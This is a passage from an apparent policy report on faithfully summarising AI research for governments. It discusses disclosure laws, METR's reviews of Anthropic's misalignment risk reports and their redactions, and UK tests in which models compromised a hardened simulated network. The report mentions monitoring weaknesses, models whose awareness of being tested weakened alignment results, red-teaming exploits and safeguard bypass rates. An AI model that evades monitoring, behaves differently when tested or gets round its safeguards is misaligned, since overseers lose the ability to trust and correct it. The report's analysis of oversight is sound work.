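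Other scientific bodies vary in how they handle declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and before reports. The IPCC keeps its declaration forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest would not by itself tell a minister how to correct a summary. A person with a financial interest in an AI company might prefer mild language about its products. But if Salvaggio is right that warnings of catastrophe make AI products sound powerful, that person might also prefer alarming language. Keeping people with a conflict away from the passages it affects is therefore more useful. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside,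 and pooled funding so that no donor's money pays for a particular publication.

They also want a firewall between the panel's scientists and its secretariat. UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and Oweke says that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office. Yet that office, headed by Amandeep Gill, now coordinates it. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But Gill described the panel's preliminary findings as "independently verified", and the resolution sets no limits on how UN officials may describe the findings, so a rule that protects only the report would not stop officials from exaggerating it.

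### Should a conference lead?

Bommasani proposes instead that scientists use the NeurIPS conference to establish what they agree on. More than 16,000 people from many countries and fields attended in 2024, so a process there could include far more researchers than a panel of 40. He suggests three trials: a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers on AI policy, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference.

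He suggests starting with technical questions that policymakers already face. One is which evaluations are good enough to use in law. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to test models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed on what those are. Another is how to decide which models a law should cover. The Biden administration required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

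NeurIPS's ties to industry are the most serious weakness. Bommasani acknowledges that companies provide much of the conference's funding and that industry has a large presence among its attendees and leaders. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But the conference can usually find a reviewer with no stake in a particular paper. It may find few people without a conflict when the subject is whether to regulate the companies that employ or fund much of the field.

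NeurIPS attendees would also have trouble with questions outside machine learning. They could judge whether a test is valid, but a summary about biological weapons needs biologists and security specialists, and one about jobs needs economists. People who answer a conference survey might differ from those who ignore it, as critics say of the AI Impacts survey.

The proposal also has no clear way of reaching ministers. Governments would not choose the questions or nominate the experts, so researchers could find the results credible even if officials did not find them relevant and countries whose scientists rarely attend NeurIPS did not see them as legitimate. Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is not the conference's job, but he replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope.

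The UN panel has become the greater obstacle since Bommasani wrote the paper. He warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it, and the panel now has a mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree. NeurIPS could avoid competing with the panel by advising on measurement methods, which the panel could then cite.

### Matching the design to the finding

A government institute is usually the best author for a summary of a test of a named AI system. It can run the test, answer a minister's questions and correct the summary quickly. Its scientists should have the final say on the text, and any comment from a minister should appear separately under the minister's name. If the result affects trade or a rival country's companies, an institute in another country should check it, because the first government has a stake in the result.

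Experts should have full discretion over how the summary describes disputed dangers such as loss of control. Governments that host AI companies have reasons to understate these findings, while governments that want to restrict foreign products have reasons to overstate them. A team like Bengio's can describe these dangers well if it reports how many members disagree and why. Experts should also have full discretion over comparisons between countries and findings about which company caused a failure, since the IPCC's record suggests that negotiators are most likely to remove statements that assign responsibility.

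After a new incident, a small group of experts that can publish within weeks should write the summary. The UN panel's briefs could serve this purpose if the panel labelled them provisional and revised them when investigators learned more. A NeurIPS working group that publishes its members' interests would be a reasonable adviser on technical methods, such as how to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

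The benefits of line-by-line approval outweigh its drawbacks when governments need a shared set of facts before they can act together. To agree a treaty on reporting serious AI incidents to one another, for example, they would need to agree on what counts as an incident, and on what is known about how often incidents happen and how quickly one could spread across borders. Their delegates could approve a page or two on these points in a few days.

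The experts should publish their own summary first. If governments then removed a sentence from the approved version, anyone could compare the two and see what was missing.

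## What do developers tell governments, and what may they leave out?

Governments depend on AI companies' assessments of their own models for much of what they know about frontier models, the most capable ones, because developers run many of the tests and are the first to see what an unreleased model can do. Outsiders usually see only the version of an assessment that the company chose to publish, so they cannot compare it with other versions.

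### What the law requires

California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

These companies must publish a framework every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the framework must describe how the company identifies, reduces and governs catastrophic risks. When they release a new model or substantially change an old one, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, gives the results and states whether outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that a system card, the document that introduces a product, can meet this requirement.

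Developers also send the state two other documents that are not public. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The developer can submit this summary confidentially, according to the legislation tracker GovBuddy. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the state may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies.

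New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The biggest difference for officials is that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that could pose systemic risks, and publish a summary if outsiders need one to assess or reduce those risks.

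| Document | Who receives it | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California: framework and transparency report | The public | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | The full assessment |
| New York: framework and transparency report | The public | Much the same as in California |
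| EU code: model report | AI Office | Only what national security law obliges it to remove |
| EU code: summary of the model report | The public | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

An EU official can therefore compare the public summary with the full model report and see what the summary leaves out, but a Californian official who receives a summary of internal risks has nothing to compare it with.

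California law has two protections against misleading redactions. A developer that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In principle, this ban could cover a summary that misleads only through what it omits.

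### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July and raises the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low".

Anthropic justified this rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed was very unlikely. It also argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

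On 20 October, METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

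They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By the working test, the public version distorted the full report, because its readers would think better of the monitoring than the full report justified. It was a distortion even if Anthropic had a good reason to withhold every example.

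A drafter could accurately summarise the review in either of these ways:

- An independent reviewer agrees that the risk is low.
- An independent reviewer finds the company's safety report inadequate.

A minister who reads only the first sentence may think METR has confirmed that Anthropic's safeguards work, and may expect the next model to be just as safe. But if the risk is low because the models cannot yet do enough damage, a more capable model could remove the main reason for reassurance. If the minister reads only the second sentence, they may think METR considers the models dangerous, and could stop their department from using them.

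A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", includes both METR's criticism and its conclusion, which is much better than giving only one. However, "affirms" is too strong for a best guess, and the heading leaves out the date and the reason.

A faithful version needs a little more space:

METR's best guess is that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It does not think Anthropic's evidence is enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, which included examples, missing from the public report, that made the company's monitoring look weaker.

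If there is room for only one sentence, the drafter should keep METR's reason and its doubt: "METR thinks the risk was probably low in July 2026 because the models' capabilities were limited, but doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk."

Earlier, in March, METR had agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment test results. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. There is no such evidence for a model that only the company's staff have used.

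In May, METR went further, saying it did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research and development. An official who remembers only that METR "usually agrees" with Anthropic would miss this disagreement.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report's wording also differed between its public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their statements on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed-up matters to governments because a company that uses AI to build better AI could advance faster than they can respond.

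| Public version | Private version |
|---|---|
| AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The central estimate is just below 2, and is more likely too high than too low |
| | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence is compatible with that number, and Anthropic had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But "not yet" suggests that the speed-up was clearly below 2, and readers of only the public version would not learn that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

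Secrecy does not seem to explain the difference. Anthropic had already told its rivals that the speed-up was below 2, so they would have gained little from learning that it was uncertain.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A summary could easily leave out either finding. A government that plans to act when a company crosses its threshold needs the second at least as much as the first.

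On the same day, 5 November, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was advancing. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

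According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could check only part of the assessment. The published part includes an analysis of benchmark scores, which had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

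The study also reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The sentence "AI makes Anthropic's researchers 12 times faster" would fairly report what the staff said, but a minister could mistake the figure for the rate at which the company's models are improving. The two differ because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may not lead to a better model.

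### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strongest for details an attacker could use directly, such as how a model got past a monitoring system.

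The commercial reason is weaker but reasonable. A company that spends heavily on a new training method will not want to reveal it to competitors in a safety report. If it had to publish everything in its risk assessments, it might also write less in them, which would leave its own managers and any outside reviewer worse informed.

Commercial and safety reasons for leaving information out can overlap. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping rivals would cost Anthropic money, and it could also make AI more dangerous if those rivals then moved faster than their safeguards allowed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other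 companies how to go faster.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of a redaction protects the public and how much protects the company. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Neither reason justifies hiding whether the withheld evidence would strengthen or weaken a developer's claims. Anthropic could have written in its August report that the examples it withheld made its monitoring look weaker, without describing any of them. A minister would then know not to rely too heavily on the monitoring, and an attacker would learn little.

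### What governments withhold

Governments also keep findings and methods from each other and from the public. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but decided not to publish it. The framework follows a June executive order that, according to Lawfare, called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

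One argument for keeping the tests secret is that developers could train their models to pass any questions they had seen. That argument does not apply to the rest of a framework, such as which dangers the government tests for, what result would cause concern and what happens next. Without those details, an official in another country who reads that a model "went through US government testing" cannot tell whether the testing had a pass mark or whether the model met it.

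In August 2025, WIRED reported on an earlier case, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) never published a report on a completed red-teaming exercise. In such exercises, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Over two days at a security conference in October 2024, researchers found 139 new ways to do this to AI systems, for example by getting them to produce misinformation or leak personal data. They also found shortcomings in a NIST framework meant to help companies test their systems.

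People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST held back the report, along with other AI documents, for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, NIST didn't withhold it for security or commercial reasons. Withholding the report affected more than the systems in the exercise, because companies and other governments could keep using the framework without learning about its faults.

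### The UK committee's proposals

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. One is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee recommended that the government close all ten, and said that several kinds of action may be necessary, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

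The committee praised the AI Security Institute's work but pointed out that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. That cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before its release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ". If a company called a model safe in its summary and the institute disagreed, a minister might hear both views but have no power to delay the release.

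The committee separately lists other gaps that directly affect verification, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and safety evidence before release. An independent body with no right to see the model or the full assessment could verify only what the company chose to show it.

The report is a recommendation from MPs, and the UK still has no law on frontier AI safety. The committee also says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. Ministers cannot decide this well if the companies choose what evidence to show them.

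### What would help

The simplest remedy is for every author to state what evidence they could see and what control the company had over the text. METR had very different access for its two autumn reviews of Anthropic, although the reviews look alike in a headline.

| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report only | Internal report, unreleased models' scores, training data and interviews |
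| Anthropic's control | Could veto or redact the review | Could redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Could METR test the unreleased models? | No | No; it did not ask to |

The table also shows why "no redactions" should not reassure readers too much. METR published the October review in full, but the public could not see the withheld examples that had affected its judgement. In November, METR saw far more material but a smaller share of it reached readers.

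A good statement about redactions can be short enough for a minister's adviser to understand in a few seconds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement depends on the reviewer's judgement of what is important, so it works best with a list of what is missing.

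Such a list, or redaction log, is the second remedy. METR's November assessment comes close to one, because it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A log for officials should also say how each redaction affects the conclusion, as in this invented example:

| What is missing | Reason | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Three cases in which monitoring failed | Security | Monitoring looks weaker |
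| Cost of training the model | Commercial | None |
| Results of an unreleased model on a cyberattack test | Security and commercial | Risk looks higher |

The third column matters most because it shows whether the public version is too reassuring or too alarming. A log has limits, though. METR found that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. A company could also write entries too vague to mean anything, and a reader would not be able to tell.

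Someone with access to the full text therefore has to compare it with the public version and say whether a reader of the public version would reach a different conclusion. This has already happened on a small scale. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. For the review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

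Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is the wrong body to do this because it has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

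METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows whether a company would let a reviewer announce that its models were too dangerous to use. Gyges is right that a reviewer whose access depends on the company's goodwill cannot guarantee that ministers will hear such a finding.

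Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders cannot yet verify companies' claims about loss of control the way an auditor checks accounts. Companies do not make standardised claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on alignment tests. Officially certifying a model as "verified safe" would therefore overstate the evidence.

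Comparing the public version of a report with the full one is much easier than judging whether the full one is right. A reviewer does not need a settled science of misalignment to notice that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" is missing from the public version. The reviewer should say only whether the public version is faithful to the full one, and leave the full version's accuracy to other experts.

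A public body with a legal right to the full report could best make this comparison. The EU's AI Office already receives full model reports from companies that have signed the code. California could let a cleared official in its Office of Emergency Services read the full assessments behind the summaries it receives, and the UK could give its AI Security Institute a similar power. The reviewer should be free to publish a conclusion without the company's permission, even if the evidence stays secret.

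Such a reviewer could also check older documents. California requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, so an official with the right to read it could find out whether a summary that reassured a minister had left out reasons for concern.

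## Which rules would keep a summary faithful?

An outside reviewer who compares a report's public version with the full one finds a distortion only after someone has written it. Drafters can catch many distortions earlier by following seven rules. The table gives the main support for each rule and its main drawback.

| Rule | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Link every sentence to a source passage | Borrowed from the IPCC | Drafting time |
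| Label findings, inferences and options | Borrowed from advisory bodies that separate evidence from policy | Length |
| Check for both overstatement and understatement | Reasoned, though studies show that both errors occur | Reviewers' time |
| Test the summary on readers | Similar tests used in health care trials | Delay |
| Publish changes to the authors' draft | Borrowed from the IPCC | Less candid discussion |
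| Give press releases the same scientific review | Reasoned from the UN panel's September release | Speed and news coverage |
| Set dates and events for revision | Reasoned from how quickly AI results go out of date | Continuing work |

### From the source to the press release

For every sentence in the summary, the drafter records the page and exact words that support it, along with any condition the sentence leaves out. A colleague then checks each entry. IPCC summaries already print chapter references beside their statements, but the exact words matter as much as the page. If Bengio's team had put "introduced by the competition organisers" next to "present in real software", a checker would probably have noticed the difference.

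A summary should take its wording from the body of the source. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussion sections. Machine learning abstracts may also have become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in these abstracts after language models came into wide use. AI-assisted writing could explain the fall, but the study does not prove it.

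Drafters may need to trace a test score back to the version of the test, the part of it and the measure that produced the score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a public tool that does this for about 100,000 results. In one of their examples, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH rests on its accuracy on one part of one version of the test. They also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. Drafters will therefore often find gaps in the source, and should state any that could change a decision.

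Labelling each statement as a finding, an inference or a recommendation keeps advice from looking like evidence. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a finding that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated network in every completed run. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its staff inferred from this that AI's cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April. Another government agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, then published advice titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That title combines the inference with a recommendation and omits the finding. The agency's job is to give advice, but a drafter who copied its title under "findings" would make that advice look like a test result. If the drafter put it under "options" instead, a minister would expect to see alternatives too.

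A source table covers only the sentences in the summary, so it cannot show what the summary omits. Before reading the summary, another reviewer should read the full report and list the findings and conditions that could change a minister's decision. The reviewer should then read the summary twice, once for anything that could leave the minister too alarmed and once for anything that could leave them too calm, because someone who looks only for exaggeration will keep adding caveats.

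If officials or companies can ask for changes, the authors should publish their own draft beside the final text, with the reason for each change of meaning and the name of whoever requested it. Without this record, a reader who notices that a condition is missing cannot tell whether a scientist cut it for length or a government wanted it removed. A redaction log alone would not cover rewording. Even the fuller record may be incomplete, because officials may make sensitive requests by phone and authors may censor themselves before the first draft.

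The record should include language edits too. According to Carnegie Science, Mach and colleagues suggested that professional science editors could help review IPCC summaries to keep them accessible without losing meaning. Editors would probably help, but a simpler phrase can also strengthen a claim, as "unravelling" did in the UN panel's September press release.

The scientists who approve the summary should therefore approve the press release, including its headline and any quotation that describes the findings. With a source table, the writers of the September release would have had to find support for "unravelling" in the brief or remove the word. Panel members could still give their opinions, labelled as such. However, scientists would have to be available at short notice, and journalists may ignore a careful headline.

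Finally, each summary needs a date for its next review and a list of events that would bring the review forward. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, found that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The AI Security Institute later reported that the same model had compromised a hardened network in all 11 runs that finished. The two evaluators used different targets, so both can be right, but an official relying on a summary of the first evaluation would now underestimate the risk. A useful trigger would have been "Revise this if any evaluator reports a successful attack on a hardened network."

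### Testing a summary on readers

All of these checks depend on experts, who may not notice how a sentence will strike someone new to the subject. A reader test asks such people directly. The authors recruit officials who resemble the intended audience and have not seen the full report. Each reads the summary for as long as a busy adviser would, puts it away and answers three questions in writing:

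- What does the summary claim?
- How sure are its authors?
- What, if anything, does it recommend?

An author and someone who did not work on the summary separately compare the answers with the underlying report. They mark each answer as supported, too strong or too weak, and note anything important that readers missed. If several readers make the same mistake, the authors rewrite the sentence and test it on new readers, because the first group now knows what to look for.

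Testing a summary on even a few readers can reveal common misunderstandings. If one reader in five would misunderstand a sentence, a test with ten readers has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one who does. If only one reader in ten would misunderstand it, the chance is 65% with ten readers and 88% with twenty.

Health researchers have run large trials that resemble this test. The international organisation Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a medical question. Each review has a scientific abstract and a plain-language summary. In *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, Alderdice, McNeill and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 813 student midwives at nine universities in the UK and Ireland to read either the abstracts or the plain-language summaries of two reviews, with or without the authors' conclusions.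 One review had clear findings and the other had uncertain findings. Students chose which of six statements best described each review, and the researchers compared their choices with an answer agreed by an expert panel.

For the clear review, 59.6% of students with the abstract and 64.2% with the plain-language summary chose correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than half understood the uncertain one. The trial's published totals give these results for it:

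| Version of the uncertain review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Abstract with conclusions | 43% |
| Abstract without conclusions | 42% |
| Plain-language summary with conclusions | 46% |
| Plain-language summary without conclusions | 33% |

Plain language alone did not solve the problem, and readers of the plain-language version did worst when they had to work out the conclusion themselves. Because many AI findings are uncertain, a drafter should state outright what the evidence can and cannot show, even if the conditions already imply it.

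Trials of other formats have mixed results. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review of research on people who write clinical guidelines, describes a small trial of "summary of findings" tables, which set out the main results in numbers. Among participants given the table, 93% correctly answered a question about patients' risk without treatment and 87% correctly answered one about their risk with treatment, compared with 44% and 11% of those without the table. But two of the five trials in the review found no significant difference between formats.

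Some choices of wording seem to matter less. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two trials in Croatia. Comprehension did not differ between positive and negative wording in the trial of 91 people, or between percentages and frequencies in the trial of 245. Trials of this size could miss a modest effect.

Readers can also learn the facts in a summary and still misunderstand the document. *Plain language summaries*, another systematic review, describes a trial in which a more structured format with numbers improved readers' knowledge, but their understanding of the summary's purpose was poor with either format. That is one reason to ask officials what they think the summary recommends.

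These trials show that researchers can measure misunderstanding, and that format sometimes changes it. They compared finished formats, so they don't show how much a summary improves when its writers respond to readers' mistakes. The midwives also chose from a list that included the right answer. Officials who had to write their own answers would probably do worse, but the summary's writers would learn more about what the officials had misunderstood.

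### One result, three summaries

The December test shows how easily true sentences can mislead in either direction. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

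A drafter who wanted to alarm a minister could write:

> In UK government tests, OpenAI's latest AI broke into a hardened network without human help every time, in as little as 5 hours 18 minutes and for about $50.

All of this is true, but the minister might conclude that anyone with $50 could break into their department in an afternoon. The time and cost also come from the fastest of 12 runs. The median was 15.4 hours and $168, which Constantin (2026) reports further down in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Shanklin (2026) also put the best case in the headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with five months of human work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those five months building the test, so the contrast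 does not compare human attackers with AI ones.

A drafter who wanted to reassure the minister could write:

> Two OpenAI models completed a simulated hacking exercise after a setup error gave them a head start. The network was smaller than most companies', and nobody was monitoring it. The models' cyber safeguards were off.

This is also true, but it suggests that flaws in the test produced the result. The minister would not learn that the network was hardened, that the models worked unaided or that they succeeded in every completed run.

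A faithful version needs 59 words:

> In UK government tests reported in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network unaided in all 23 completed runs. The models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the network, and a setup error gave them extra initial access. The tests do not show whether public versions could break into real companies.

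The table gives the reason for each part and the likely effect of leaving it out.

| Words | Reason to keep them | Reader's likely error without them |
|---|---|---|
| "In UK government tests reported in December 2026" | OpenAI did not run the tests, and newer models may do better. | Trusts the result too little now, or too much later |
| "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra" | GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and the institute has not yet tested other companies' models on this network. | Too alarmed about other models |
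| "hardened" | The network had strong controls and no planted way in. | Too calm |
| "simulated company network" | The models did not attack a real company. | Too alarmed |
| "unaided" | No human guided the attack. | Too calm about attackers with little skill |
| "in all 23 completed runs" | The count shows both consistency and sample size. One further run stopped because of an unrelated fault. | Thinks the models got lucky, or that they can never fail |
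| "Their cyber safeguards were off" | Public versions refuse many such requests. | Too alarmed about ordinary users |
| "nobody was monitoring the network" | A security team might have noticed and responded. | Too alarmed |
| "a setup error gave them extra initial access" | The models started as if an attacker already had a foothold, though without login details. | Too alarmed about attacks from outside |
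| "The tests do not show whether public versions could break into real companies" | Readers may not draw this conclusion from the conditions alone. | Too alarmed or too calm |

Some near-synonyms would change the meaning. "Undefended" would be wrong because the network had automated security controls. "Always" would overstate "in all 23 completed runs". By the usual 95% standard, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, and 11 in 11 with a rate as low as 76%.

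Even a summary this short should mention the safeguards, which are the subject of one of the two sentences in the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But "safeguards were off" should not imply that safeguards solve the problem. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still got through. OpenAI also offers approved security users a version that refuses less. The summary's last sentence therefore uses "whether", which leaves both answers open.

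The faithful version omits the cost, the running time and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. A longer summary should mention the failure, because OpenAI had released that model only in July and a minister deciding how urgently to act would want to know about it. It should also say that the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the test showed. The institute plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold, and the results would be another reason to revise the summary.

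### Summaries written by AI

A drafter may ask a language model to summarise the findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It looked for three changes: dropping a number or a limit on who the result applied to, turning a past result into a present-tense claim, and turning a description into advice.

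Six of the ten models made broader claims than the abstracts did, more often than chance would explain. The worst three, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. One original reported that two doses of a diabetes drug had controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, but LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

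For the medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with ones that experts had written for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for AI as for the experts, with a 95% interval from 3.06 to 7.70. In their abstract, they describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement because odds are not probabilities. If 40% of the expert summaries contained a broad generalisation, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23 for the AI summaries, or a probability of 76%, which is less than double the experts' 40%.

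Their standard is also stricter than asking whether readers reach a wrong conclusion. They counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an error, though few ministers would notice it. Leaving out the dose, the duration and the placebo comparison is more serious.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made their summaries worse, raising the odds of a broad generalisation to 1.9 times those with a simple request for a summary. A setting that makes a model's output less random cut the odds by 76%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the advice to prefer particular ones is out of date.

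Newer models can make the opposite mistake of weakening claims too much. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%, compared with 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers asked the models only to polish the text, none added unsupported caveats.

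Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample of changes with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes were retractions, of which 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. They also agreed that, of 60 added caveats, most of them by GPT-6 Astra, 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. The study tested revision, so it does not show how often these models would distort a summary, but it gives drafters reason not to assume that AI always exaggerates.

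Using another AI model as the judge may not help. Two AI reviewers in the same study gave paragraphs lower scores after the researchers removed only the added caveats, even though most of the caveats the students checked were redundant. A drafter who kept revising a summary until an AI reviewer gave it a high score could end up with one full of needless caveats.

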